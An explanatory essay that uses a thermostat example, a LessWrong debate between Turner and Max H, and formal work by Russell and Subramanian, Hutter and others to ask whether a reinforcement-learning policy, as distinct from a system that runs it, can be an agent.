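# Can a policy be an agent, or only a system that runs it?

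## What is a policy, and what does it mean to run one?

In artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on the inputs received so far. The term is used mainly in reinforcement learning, which studies how a system can learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A chess program's policy pairs board positions with moves, and a thermostat's policy pairs temperatures with heater settings. Researchers often use "policy" and "agent" interchangeably. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, an introduction for newcomers, explains that people write "policy" where they mean "agent" because the policy is more or less the agent's brain. Whether this is harmless shorthand or a mistake about what kind of thing a policy is depends a good deal on what "policy" refers to in each case.

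"Agent" has no agreed definition. In the minimal sense, an agent is something that acts on an environment based on what it receives from that environment.

"Policy" can refer to at least four things: a mathematical function from inputs to actions; a program or neural network that computes the function; an encoding of the program, such as a file on a disk; and a running system, meaning a machine executing the program with live connections to an environment. A thermostat is simple enough to illustrate all four.

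### The function

Suppose the thermostat's rule is "heater on if the temperature is below 20°C, otherwise off". As a function, with the customary letter π for a policy and T for the temperature:

$$\pi(T) = \begin{cases} \text{on} & \text{if } T < 20 \\ \text{off} & \text{if } T \geq 20 \end{cases}$$

Mathematically, this is a set of pairs: (18, on), (19, on), (20, off), (21, off), and so on. The pairs have no dates and no order in time.

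*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, defines a policy roughly as "a mapping from perceived states of the environment to actions". This definition leaves open how the mapping is computed. A policy may be a simple function or a lookup table (an explicit list of every possible input with its action), or it may require a long computation, such as a search through possible futures. It may also be stochastic, meaning it assigns a probability to each action instead of picking one.

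Some policies need more than the latest reading. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on below 19°C, turns it off above 21°C, and leaves it as it was in between. At 20°C, the correct output depends on whether the room was last too cold or too warm, so the function's input has to be a history of readings. Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, call a function from histories to actions the agent function. Russell and Devika Subramanian have also defined it formally. If the readings are whole degrees from −30 to 50, there are 81 possible readings, and a table covering every history of ten readings has 81¹⁰ rows, about 12 billion billion. Russell and Norvig point out that for most agents the table is infinite unless somebody limits the length of the history.

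### The program and the file

The original thermostat needs only two lines of code:

```
if temperature < 20: heater = on
else: heater = off
```

The thermostat's rule "if the reading is below 20, turn the heater on; otherwise, turn it off" is a program, a finite text that a machine can run. Other programs compute the same function from readings to heater settings. For example, a program could subtract 20 from the reading and check whether the result is negative, or it could test for "20 or more" first. These programs differ in length and perhaps in speed. Since the function has no length, a person who calls the thermostat's policy "short" is talking about a program.

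Russell and Norvig also distinguish the abstract agent function from a concrete agent program. But they describe the program as "running within some physical system", which combines the program's text and the machine executing it in one phrase. In *Intelligent agents*, lecture slides adapted from the textbook's own, Roli treats the two separately, with the program running on a physical architecture to produce the function. The architecture is the machine that carries out the program step by step and connects it to the world.

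An encoding is a physical record of the program. The two lines above contain 50 characters and a line break, which take up 51 bytes at one byte per character. Those bytes could be stored in a chip on the wall or on a back-up disk in another city, and the same text could be printed on paper. An encoding has a location and an age, and people can copy it, lose it or steal it. It can also sit in a drawer for ten years without a heater ever switching on. *The Abstraction*, a chapter of an operating systems textbook (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019), calls a program in this condition "a lifeless thing".

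### The running system

The Arpaci-Dusseaus describe how an ordinary computer turns a program file into a running program, which they call a process. The operating system copies the code from disk into memory, sets aside more memory for the program's working data, and prepares the connections for input and output. Under UNIX, every new process starts with three connections, for input, output and error messages. The operating system then jumps to the program's first instruction, which starts the process. A cheap thermostat may have no operating system, but hardware still has to fetch the instructions, hold the reading, and connect the thermometer and the heater.

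A process has a state that the file lacks: the contents of its memory, the values in the processor's registers, and a counter that marks the next instruction. One file can also give rise to many processes. *Processes*, a set of University of Washington course notes, describes each of them as "a separate, independent process" even when all of them run copies of one program. Similarly, two flats with the same model of thermostat have two instances of one policy.

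Suppose the architecture executes the two lines once a minute. The room starts at 18°C, warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on, and cools by one degree a minute when it is off.

| Minute | Reading | Output | Effect on the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18°C | on | warms to 19°C |
| 1 | 19°C | on | warms to 20°C |
| 2 | 20°C | off | cools to 19°C |
| 3 | 19°C | on | warms to 20°C |
| 4 | 20°C | off | cools to 19°C |

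After that the temperature goes back and forth between 19 and 20 for as long as the power lasts.

This trace has several things that the function, the program and the file lack. Its events happen at particular times, such as minute 2, when the heater first goes off. They also happen in an order, and some repeat. The function contains the pairs (19, on) and (5, on) once each, but in the trace (19, on) occurs at minutes 1 and 3, and (5, on) never occurs. Finally, outputs affect later inputs. The reading at minute 1 is 19 because the output at minute 0 was "on".

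The same policy π can produce different traces in different surroundings. If the room starts at 23°C, the readings are 23, 22, 21, 20, 19, 20. If the heater has blown a fuse, the readings are 18, 17, 16, and the policy correctly outputs "on" each time, but this has no effect. To work out a trace, one needs to know the starting temperature and how the room responds to heat, and π contains neither.

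The table is itself only a description. Anyone can fill it in with a pencil, and no room gets warmer.

The two lines of code contain no instruction to repeat. The repetition comes from the architecture or from a longer program wrapped around them, and in either case a machine has to carry it out. In ordinary usage, a "running system" also includes stretches in which none of the program's instructions are executing. The Arpaci-Dusseaus distinguish processes that are running, ready to run, or blocked while they wait for something such as data from a disk. In one of their sample traces, a process runs for three time steps, requests input or output, stays blocked for three more while another process uses the processor, and runs again only at step nine. A thermostat waiting out the minute between readings is much like that process.

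### The loop in general terms

The thermostat's trace follows the basic pattern of reinforcement learning, which Sutton and Barto describe in discrete steps. At step *t* the agent receives a state *S*ₜ and selects an action *A*ₜ. One step later it receives a reward *R*ₜ₊₁ and enters a new state *S*ₜ₊₁. The result is a trajectory, *S*₀, *A*₀, *R*₁, *S*₁, *A*₁, *R*₂, and so on. The thermostat has no rewards, so its trajectory is 18, on, 19, on, 20, off, 19.

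The same authors write that the policy "alone is sufficient to determine behavior". This is right if behaviour means the output for each input. If it means what goes on in the room, the policy is one factor among three, as Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2014), in *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, make explicit. They divide each step of the loop into a sensor channel β, which gives the probability of a reading *s* when the world is in state *w*; the policy π, which gives the probability of an action *a* after that reading; and a world channel α, which gives the probability that the world then moves to a new state *w*′. The probability of the whole step is the product:

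$$\beta(w; s) \times \pi(s; a) \times \alpha(w, a; w')$$

Multiplying these products over successive steps gives the probability of an entire trajectory. With an accurate thermometer and a perfectly regular room, every factor is 0 or 1, so the table above could list a single course of events.

Montúfar and colleagues reserve the word "behaviour" for the sequence of world states, such as the movements of a walking robot's body. In this sense, different policies can produce the same behaviour. For example, a faulty thermostat might follow the same rule as a working one, except that it outputs "on" at 35°C. In a room that never gets above 30°C, the two thermostats would heat identically even though their policies differ.

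### Body and controller

In *Agents and Environments*, a section of their AI textbook, Poole and Mackworth divide an agent into a body and a controller. The body includes sensors, which convert stimuli into percepts, and actuators, which convert commands into actions. The controller receives the percepts and sends the commands. In the thermostat, the thermometer and the heater switch are the body, and the chip that runs the two lines is the controller. A command can fail to produce the intended action, as with the blown fuse.

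Poole and Mackworth also separate function from mechanism. They call a function from an agent's history to its next command a transduction, and a controller "an implementation of a transduction". Their example is a system that buys toilet paper for a household. If the price is below 90% of its 20-day average and fewer than 60 rolls are left, the system orders 48. If not, it orders 12 when fewer than 12 are left, and otherwise orders nothing. The function takes the whole price history as input, but the controller can use only the current percept and what it has kept in memory. It can store the last 20 prices, or a running estimate of the average that it updates each day. The running estimate is easier to maintain but gives more weight to recent prices, so a controller that uses it computes a slightly different function.

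Something therefore has to carry memory from one step to the next. In the reinforcement learning library documented in TensorFlow's *Policies*, each call to a policy returns an action and a state, and the surrounding loop has to pass that state into the next call.

These sources draw the boundary of the agent in different places. Poole and Mackworth include the thermometer in the agent. Sutton and Barto would usually put it in the environment, along with a robot's motors or a person's muscles, because they treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside it. Their "agent" is close to Poole and Mackworth's "controller", and they say in a footnote that engineers use "controller" to mean "agent". In TensorFlow's library, an agent can contain several policies, such as one being trained for later use and a noisier one for collecting data, and programmers can save a policy and use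 it without the agent. Where the boundary lies is a separate question from whether a thermostat is an agent in any richer sense.

### A neural network in place of the rule

The same separation applies when a neural network replaces the two lines, though the program now has more parts. A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear step between layers. The sample network in OpenAI's introduction has two hidden layers of 64 units each. A network of that shape with one input, the temperature, and two outputs, scores for "on" and "off", has 4,418 adjustable numbers, usually called weights. At four bytes each, they fill a file of about 18 kilobytes.

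As reproduced by AGORA, *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI models, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". The word "helps" is accurate, because a list of 4,418 numbers computes nothing until code specifies which number multiplies what, and even then the network outputs only scores.

Turning scores into an output takes a sampling procedure. Suppose that at 19°C the network's scores are 2 for "on" and 0 for "off". A standard formula, the softmax, raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which here gives "on" a probability of 0.88 and "off" 0.12. The program can then draw at random with those odds. Or it can be greedy and always take the likeliest option, so that "on" comes out every time. Or it can divide the scores by 2 before applying the formula,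 which flattens the odds to 0.73 and 0.27. (Practitioners call that divisor the temperature, which is unlucky in an example about thermostats.)

So one weights file can yield several policies. In an example from TensorFlow's documentation, a network with three possible actions receives two identical observations. Random sampling produced action 2 for one observation and action 0 for the other, while a greedy wrapper around the same network produced action 0 for both. The weights, the code and the sampling procedure together determine the policy, in the sense of a function.

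When a policy is stochastic, the action chosen at each step also exists only in a run. The function assigns "on" a fixed probability of 0.88 at 19°C, but whether the heater turns on at minute 1 varies from run to run. In about one run out of eight, it stays off and the room falls back to 18°C.

The loop can also be much shorter than the thermostat's, which runs through the room. In a language model the possible outputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each step the surrounding program appends the chosen token to the text and feeds the longer text back in, so if the input was "The heater is" and the output was "off", the next input is "The heater is off". The model's weights stay the same throughout. A policy whose parameters no longer change is called frozen, but it can still produce a different output at every step because its inputs differ. The thermostat's rule was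 frozen too, and the heater switched three times between minute 0 and minute 4. Learning, by contrast, changes the policy itself, so a system that learns as it operates has a succession of policies. Sutton and Barto accordingly describe a policy as the learner's way of behaving "at a given time".

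## What is the argument that a policy cannot be an agent?

The claim that a policy is the wrong kind of thing to be an agent comes from a comment on Alex Turner's *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* (2023), a post on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write. ("RL" is reinforcement learning.) Turner also wants researchers to stop calling the networks that training produces "agents", but he has a different objection, which is easy to confuse with this one. The commenter, Max H, agrees with Turner that the word misleads people, but he thinks that applying it to a policy is also a more basic mistake.

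In earlier comments on another LessWrong post, *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities*, one participant asked writers who discuss both policies and agents to keep the two distinct. Another, apparently Turner, agreed and promised a post about it.

### Turner's objection

Turner objects that calling a trained network an "agent" assumes that it makes plans and pursues goals. He considers it an open question whether trained networks do this, and an important one, because he expects most of the risk of human extinction from AI to come from systems that do. He compares researchers who assume the answer before investigating to a detective who picks one suspect and starts calling him the criminal.

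He also argues that the name is no evidence about what training produces. The usage goes back at least to the first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook in 1995, well before today's large networks, so nobody chose the word after studying how such networks work. Turner reviews several reasons for thinking that reinforcement learning does produce goal-directed systems and finds most of them weak, though he leans towards that view. One commenter offers the further reason that rewards in reinforcement learning are often sparse, so training leaves a system free to develop its own intermediate aims, whereas training on prediction corrects every output. Experiments could test claims like these.

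Turner would accept calling a network's computation "agentic" once someone had found that it works that way, for instance that it searches a few moves ahead for the outcome with the most diamonds. His *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024) returns to the theme and quotes a complaint from an old memo about programmers who give their routines names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL".

### Max H's objection

Max H points out that a trained network produces no behaviour until somebody builds a system that samples from it repeatedly and connects its inputs and outputs to a simulated game or a robot. He calls the result the embodied system. He thinks that this system might be an agent, but that calling the policy itself an agent is "actually a type error, and not just misleading".

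The term "type error" comes from programming, where it means that an operation has received a value of the wrong kind, as when a program asks for the square root of the word "Tuesday". Philosophers call a similar error a category mistake. For example, it is a category mistake to call a recipe tasty if one means the recipe itself and not the dish, because even an improved recipe has no taste.

Another commenter replied that the embodied system need not be an agent either. Max H agreed and said his point was "even weaker": "the policy itself is just a function, so it can't be an agent." A system that repeatedly executes the policy while connected to real or simulated inputs and outputs might or might not be an agent.

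Either objection can apply without the other. If researchers looked inside a network and found that it searches for ways to reach a goal, that would remove Turner's reservation about the word but not Max H's, because the policy would still be a mapping from inputs to outputs, however clever the computation behind it. A thermostat on a wall avoids Max H's objection because it is running and connected to a room, but Turner's still applies, since two lines of code leave no room for planning.

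Turner's recommendation fits awkwardly with Max H's point. He defines a policy as the mapping that results from a network and a sampling procedure, yet he proposes "policy" as the name for the trained system. If that system is a robot that hits a wall, calling it a policy makes the same mistake in reverse, because a mapping can't hit a wall. Max H asked whether there was a better name for the embodied system. Turner suggested "trained system" or "embodiment" but wasn't happy with either. He said the distinction was interesting and new to him, but he was "not yet sure" that it was worth making.

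### The argument in steps

Max H gives his reason in half a sentence. With the missing premises filled in, the argument might go like this:

1. An agent is something that can act.
2. Acting is an event, which happens at some time and has effects on something.
3. A function cannot have effects.
4. So no function is an agent.
5. A policy is a function.
6. So no policy is an agent.

Premise 1 includes the word "can" because a person sitting still is an agent even while doing little. "Something" in premise 2 is deliberately broad. A program that moves a character through a simulated maze changes a computer's memory, and Max H accepts simulated connections. A thermostat whose heater has blown a fuse still changes the voltage on a wire.

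The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and there is a fairly simple case for it. Suppose the thermostat's function gives "on" below 20°C, and a second function gives "on" below 22°C. If functions exist at all, both of these exist whether or not anybody has built a thermostat. At 21°C the first gives "off" and the second gives "on", but the heater does only one of these, and which one depends on the chip wired to it. If the functions had effects of their own, it would be hard to explain why the second has none in this room.

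The function can help explain what happens without causing it. Someone might object that it does make a difference, since the room got warmer at 19°C because the rule gives "on" below 20. That explanation is true, but the rule's role in it is to describe how the chip works. Similarly, arithmetic explains why nobody can arrange thirteen chairs in two equal rows, without the number thirteen physically affecting the chairs.

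People who want to call a policy an agent can reject different premises. Some formal theories define an agent as a function, and anyone who takes such a definition literally has to reject premise 1. Someone who thinks an action is just the output in an input-output pair, so that (19, on) already contains an action, rejects premise 2. Some decision theorists hold that an abstract function makes the decision wherever a machine computes that function. They have to reject premise 3, or else premise 2 in the case of deciding. Many people would reject premise 5 because by "policy" they mean a network, a file or a working robot, and they may not disagree with Max H.

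On this argument, calling a policy an agent is a type error rather than an ordinary falsehood, because premise 3 applies to every function, whatever its inputs and outputs. A function that describes brilliant chess is therefore no closer to being an agent than one that describes a thermostat's behavior. An ordinary falsehood depends on the particular case: "This network plans ahead" may be false of one network and true of another.

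These steps don't show that a running system is an agent. Premise 1 makes having effects a requirement for being an agent, but meeting that requirement isn't enough. A falling rock can break a window, and nobody would call it an agent. The commenter Max H agreed with thinks an agent must also select its actions in light of the future. A later reviewer of Turner's post argued that the training algorithm is better described as an agent than the policy it produces.

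### Files and source code

The argument does not apply to a weights file. A file is a physical thing with effects. It takes up space on a disk, and a large one slows down a back-up. Premise 3 is therefore false of files, and anyone who wants to deny that files are agents needs another reason.

*Discovering Agents* (2022), a paper by researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere, defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. It concludes that a policy learned through reinforcement learning (RL) is generally not an agent, because it is frozen after training and no longer adapts. In a comment on the paper, Roman Leventov objects to this wording. He points out that people use the phrase "learnt RL policy" for two different things: a description of how something behaves, considered in the abstract, and a stored copy of that description, for instance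 on a disk. Intuitively, he thinks, neither of them can be an agent. He would reserve "RL agent" for "a physical object that acts according to a learned policy".

Leventov's reason is different from the paper's. Engineers could remove the paper's obstacle by letting the policy keep learning after deployment, but a policy stored on a disk would fail Leventov's test even if it were a policy for learning.

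Leventov appeals only to intuition here, but an argument follows from the minimal sense of "agent", which requires both receiving and acting. A file on a disk receives no readings and sends no commands. As Leventov says elsewhere in the same comment, "Algorithms don't execute themselves", and even after a machine has loaded the file, it is the machine that receives the readings and sends the commands.

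The file strongly affects what the robot does, but that doesn't make it the agent. If someone swaps the file, a robot that used to stack boxes can sweep the floor instead, which is why people care so much about who holds the weights of a powerful model. But a new camera or a flat battery can also change what the robot does, and nobody infers that the battery was the agent. The file's influence is much richer than the battery's, which makes the file the most informative part of the system, but still only a part.

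Max H takes the same view of source code. He says the code of an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, is not an agent until somebody compiles it (translates it into machine instructions) and runs it on some substrate. He is not picky about which substrate.

### Sleep, suspension and pauses

One commenter pointed out that if only a running system can be an agent, an agent that falls asleep seems to stop being one. Max H replied that a sleeping person is still an embodied system, with processes running and senses that can wake her. She may even have arranged to be woken, by setting an alarm or asking a guard to watch over her. The commenter agreed that sleep was a poor example and proposed "suspended" or "stopped" for a program that would be agentic as soon as somebody started it.

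That description covers two different conditions. On many computers, a user can suspend a process partway through its work and resume it later. While suspended, the process executes nothing but keeps its memory and its place in the program. Source code that nobody has ever run has no such memory or place.

A tempting way to sort these cases is by a disposition to resume. A glass is fragile even when nobody is dropping it, and perhaps an inactive thing is still an agent if the right event would set it going. The sleeper passes this test, since a loud noise will wake her. Unfortunately, source code passes it too. Typing a command would set it going, and a programmer can even schedule the computer to compile and start it at midnight with nobody in the building. So a readiness to run cannot by itself separate the sleeper from the source code. It helps to ask in addition what is still happening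 and what is left over from earlier:

| Case | What is still happening | What it keeps from earlier steps | What would set it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping person | most bodily processes, including some sensing | memories, plans | a noise, an alarm, enough sleep |
| Thermostat between two readings | its timer | nothing | the timer |
| Suspended program | nothing | its memory and its place in the program | a command from outside |
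| Program saved to disk, computer off | nothing | the same, in a file | somebody switching on the computer and reloading it |
| Source code nobody has compiled | nothing | nothing | somebody compiling and starting it |

The word "resume" properly applies only to something that has already begun. The suspended program has begun and uncompiled source code has not, which gives Max H a reason to exclude the source code even when a scheduler is about to start it. Resuming does not always require stored memory. The two-line thermostat keeps nothing from one reading to the next, but its hardware continues, with the same chip still connected to the same thermometer and heater.

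A harder case for Max H is a program paused between two steps. Processors execute instructions in discrete steps, so there are always moments when one instruction has finished and the next has not begun. If an agent had to be executing something at every instant, a chess program would stop being an agent whenever it waited for its opponent, and the thermostat would be an agent for only a tiny fraction of each minute. People don't use the word that way, just as they don't stop calling someone a smoker between cigarettes. "Running" therefore has to include these pauses, as it does for an ordinary computer process, and Max H's phrase "repeatedly executing" suggests this.

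But once we allow gaps, it is not obvious how long they can be. Suppose an operator stops a chess program in mid-game, saves its memory to disk, and reloads it ten years later. Unless the program checks a clock, it plays the same move it would have played after a microsecond's pause. That is a reason to say the agent existed throughout, much as an adjourned chess game is still unfinished overnight. On the other hand, for ten years nothing would have responded if the opponent had moved. Max H's emphasis on working senses suggests he would say there was no agent during that time. Both sides can agree on every fact about the disk, the memory and the eventual move, so the disagreement here seems to be about how to use the word "agent".

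None of these cases weakens the numbered argument, because they all involve physical things that can stop and start, whereas a function has no steps to pause between. The cases do challenge the broader claim that only a running system can be an agent, which holds only if "running" includes waiting.

### Is the dispute only about words?

Some commenters thought Turner was arguing over vocabulary. One called his proposal "needlessly pedantic and a losing fight" and compared it to telling biologists not to say "matrix" because mathematicians use that word for arrays of numbers. Another leaned towards keeping the textbook word, since changing established terminology takes a lot of effort, and addressing misleading associations as they arise, for instance by saying that an RL agent may be no more than a bundle of reactions to situations.

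The same commenter pointed out that "policy" has problems as a replacement too. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing board games, the "policy network" is one part of a search through possible moves, and the search picks the move. If the policy is the whole mapping from board positions to moves, then the policy network computes something else. A third commenter was happy to call both mappings policies, one for the network alone and one for the network with the search, but after a quick look found no such usage in the AlphaZero paper.

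In the exchanges over Turner's objection, nobody claims that a function acts, and a person can still say "RL agent" and mean a system that runs. The field's definitions mostly allow for that. Sutton and Barto call the policy "the core of a reinforcement learning agent", which makes it a part of one. *Discovering Agents*, in its survey of earlier definitions, says that in decision theory and economics an agent "selects a policy", and whatever selects a policy is presumably not that policy. More recent definitions of language-model agents also fit this usage. The software developer Simon Willison settled in 2025 on "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and he quotes one from OpenAI that begins "a system that can do work independently".

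There is no official definition of an agent that settles the question. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, argue that their field has concentrated on modelling environments and neglected agents. Sensorimotor AI's *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an account of a discussion with Abel, reports his view that there is a standard model of the environment but none of the agent. *Welcoming Diverse Approaches Keeps Machine Learning Strong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes placing technologies on a spectrum of how "agentic" they are instead of arguing over the definition. This seems sensible for comparing running systems, but it does not help with functions. If premise 3 is right, all functions belong at zero, even those that describe the most agentic systems.

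Max H worried that his point was "so pedantic / boring / obvious" that nobody else would find it worth making. He said he was only distinguishing a description of a mind or algorithm from its execution, and that anyone who found this deep had probably misunderstood him.

One way to test whether a dispute is only about a word is to stop using the word and see whether any disagreement remains. Without "agent", Max H's claim is that a set of input-output pairs does nothing, while a machine that computes them does something. Most engineers would agree with that, so any dispute between them and Max H is mostly about the word. But someone who believes that an abstract function makes decisions, or that a mind written out in full is already thinking, would still disagree with Max H about what happens when no machine is running.

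An obvious distinction can still matter, because people can lose track of it in the middle of an argument. The commenter who complained of pedantry gave a good example. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents may all use one policy, so "policy" can't replace "agent" everywhere. As the commenter put it, "a multiagent algorithm doesn't have to be multipolicy." The commenter meant this as an objection to Turner's proposal, but it is also a good reason to accept Max H's distinction.

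Suppose two warehouse robots run the same policy π. If a policy is an agent, the following inference looks sound:

1. The agent in aisle 1 is π.
2. The agent in aisle 2 is π.
3. So the agent in aisle 1 is the agent in aisle 2.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is false, because the robot in aisle 1 has seen a patch of spilled oil and has a flat battery, and neither is true of the other robot. The mistake is in the premises, which identify each robot with the function that both of them compute. The inference from "π is frozen" to "the agent never changes" fails in a similar way. If π takes a history of observations as its input, the robot that has seen the oil will steer around it from then on, even though its policy is frozen.

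These mistakes can matter in practice. An operator who thinks of π as the agent may warn one robot about the oil and assume that "the agent" now knows. Or she may switch off the robot in aisle 1 and report that the agent has stopped, while the robot in aisle 2 is still moving.

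## What does running add, if theories already define agents as functions?

Many formal theories use "agent" for a function from inputs to actions, which would let a policy be an agent without any machine running it. But Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), distinguish an agent from its function. They describe an agent as "just a physical entity" that people wish to view in terms of its perceptions and actions, and they call the agent function "an entirely abstract entity". Under their definitions, it also matters whether any machine could produce the function's outputs in time, which is easy to miss if one looks only at the function.

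### Computable but not feasible

Let **O** be the set of percepts an agent can receive and **A** the set of actions it can perform. An agent function *f* pairs every history of percepts up to time *t* with an action at time *t*:

$$f: \mathbf{O}^t \to \mathbf{A}$$

A physical agent consists of a program *l* and an architecture *M*. At each time step, the architecture takes the program, the program's current internal state *i* and the latest percept *o*, and it returns a new internal state and an action:

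$$M(l, i, o) = (i', a)$$

For the thermostat with two thresholds, 19°C and 21°C, the internal state is the heater's current setting. At 20°C, the architecture therefore returns (on, on) if the heater was on and (off, off) if it was off. Applying *M* step by step to every possible history of readings gives the agent function, which Russell and Subramanian write as Agent(*l*, *M*). For this thermostat, the function pairs the history 18, 20 with "on" and the history 22, 20 with "off".

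If ℒ is the set of programs that *M* can run, the agent functions that *M* can implement are:

$$\text{Feasible}(M) = \{\, f \mid f = \text{Agent}(l, M) \text{ for some } l \in \mathcal{L}_M \,\}$$

A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output for every input. Feasibility also requires each output to come at the right moment. An architecture can execute only a limited number of instructions in one time step. If the program is still calculating when the step ends, the action for that step may be null, meaning that nothing happens.

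Russell and Subramanian's example is a personal computer playing chess against grandmasters under tournament rules. Let *f*ₒₚₜ be the agent function that earns the most points on average. A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game will eventually find the best move in any position, so the best moves are computable. But the search may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and the program loses when its clock runs out. The agent function it implements is not *f*ₒₚₜ, because it pairs the histories that come up in a real game with no move.

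Storing the answers in advance would avoid the time needed to compute them, but the table would take too much space. *Intelligent Agents*, in the textbook's 1995 edition, says a complete chess table would have about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, a number with 155 digits. Russell and Subramanian's computer has 8 megabytes of memory, or 2²⁶ bits. It can hold an enormous but finite number of different programs, whereas there are infinitely many agent functions over histories of unlimited length.

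Russell and Subramanian conclude that "perfectly rational agents do not exist" except in trivial environments. This only makes sense if an agent is not a function. The function *f*ₒₚₜ exists as much as any other function does, so if functions were agents, it would be a perfectly rational one. They say that a perfectly rational agent would *have* this function, and that no physical thing has it.

### The same program on a faster machine

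Another of their examples shows how much depends on the architecture. A program contains three procedures for making a decision, such as which bin a letter should go into. Each procedure's quality is the expected reward from following its recommendation. The first has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the second has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and the third has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The machine runs them in that order until a deadline, such as the arrival of the next letter, and then follows the recommendation of the best procedure it has completed. The deadline is equally likely to come at any time between 0 and 10 seconds.

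On this machine the procedures finish at 2, 7 and 14 seconds, so the third never finishes in time. Russell and Subramanian work out the program's expected reward as 0.25. Now suppose the same program runs on a machine that is twice as fast:

| | Original machine | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures finish at | 2, 7 and 14 s | 1, 3.5 and 7 s |
| Chance that none has finished by the deadline | 0.2 | 0.1 |
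| Chance that the best completed has quality 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Chance that the best completed has quality 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Chance that the best completed has quality 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Expected reward | 0.25 | 0.435 |

The last row multiplies each quality by its chance and adds up the results. For the faster machine:

$$0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.35 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.435$$

The two machines run the same program but have different agent functions. Suppose the deadline arrives after 5 seconds. By then, the original machine has completed only the first procedure, while the faster one has also completed the second. If the two procedures recommend different bins, the machines act differently on the same history of percepts.

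Which program is better can also depend on the machine. A program that contains only the third procedure earns 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on the original machine, which is less than 0.25. On the faster machine it finishes after 3.5 seconds and earns 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, which is more than 0.435. Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program for a given architecture, a standard they call bounded optimality, instead of the best function overall.

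The theory defines the architecture *M* as another mapping and Agent(*l*, *M*) as another function. Including the architecture adds information about what a machine would do and when, but it does not put running itself into the theory, because a machine that actually sorts letters is different from the functions that describe it.

### What did researchers call an agent in 1995?

Turner's *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* cites the 1995 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook for the habit of calling policies "agents". The textbook only partly supports him. Its official formula is "agent = architecture + program", and it says that mappings from percepts to actions "describe" agents, which agrees with what Russell and Subramanian wrote in the same year.

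The examples in its chapter on agents use the word more loosely. The chapter introduces "a very simple agent: the square-root function on a calculator", then contrasts the long table of square roots with the agent, which it calls "a nice, compact program". It also gives its sample programs names such as SKELETON-AGENT. So Turner is right that the habit is old, at least for programs, but the book doesn't define agents that way. Even the square-root function is on a calculator, whose keys supply the percepts and whose screen shows the result.

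### Why theorists write "agent" for a function

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence measure leaves the machine out altogether. It scores an agent by how well it does across a vast range of environments, with more weight on simple ones. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) gives the formula for "a policy or agent" α:

$$\Upsilon(\alpha) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\alpha$$

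*E* is roughly the set of all environments that a program could generate. *V* is the total utility that α can expect in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth.

Two robots that implement the same function have the same expected utility in every environment, and so the same score. Theorists who need only the score can therefore write α for the robot without believing that the robot is a function. Russell and Subramanian do something similar when they define the value of a program on a machine as the value of the agent function it implements.

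The shorthand also lets theorists study behaviour that no machine could produce. The best-known case is AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideally intelligent agent. It chooses its action at step *k* by a formula that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write as:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

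The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program *q* that, given the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ on a universal computer *U*, would output the observations *o* and rewards *r*. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment, and its weight halves with every extra bit of its length ℓ(*q*). The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the final step *m*. The alternating sums average over what the environment might return, and the maxima assume the best action at each later step.

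Suppose only two programs fit everything observed so far, one 10 bits long and the other 13. AIXI gives the shorter program 8 times the weight of the longer one. If one action would earn 1 point only in the shorter program's environment, and another would earn 5 points only in the longer program's environment, AIXI takes the first action, because 8 × 1 is more than 1 × 5.

AIXI, however, considers every program that fits its observations, and it is uncomputable. No program returns its exact choices, no matter how long it runs. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, AIXI is outside Feasible(*M*) for every ordinary computer *M*. If only a running system can be an agent, there has never been an AIXI agent and no ordinary computer will ever be one. The people who call AIXI an agent know it is uncomputable. They use it roughly as physicists use a frictionless plane, to find out what would follow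 if certain obstacles were absent.

### What can a theorem establish about a policy that nobody runs?

Quite a lot, it turns out. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define agents as policies that map histories and goals to actions. The goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach the workshop, then find the engineer", and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. An agent in their sense achieves every goal up to depth *n* with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its policy determines an approximate model of the environment. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the model's estimate of it is off by at most:

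$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a fifty-fifty transition, the error is at most 0.1 if the policy is optimal (δ = 0) up to depth 51, and at most 0.05 if it is optimal up to depth 201.

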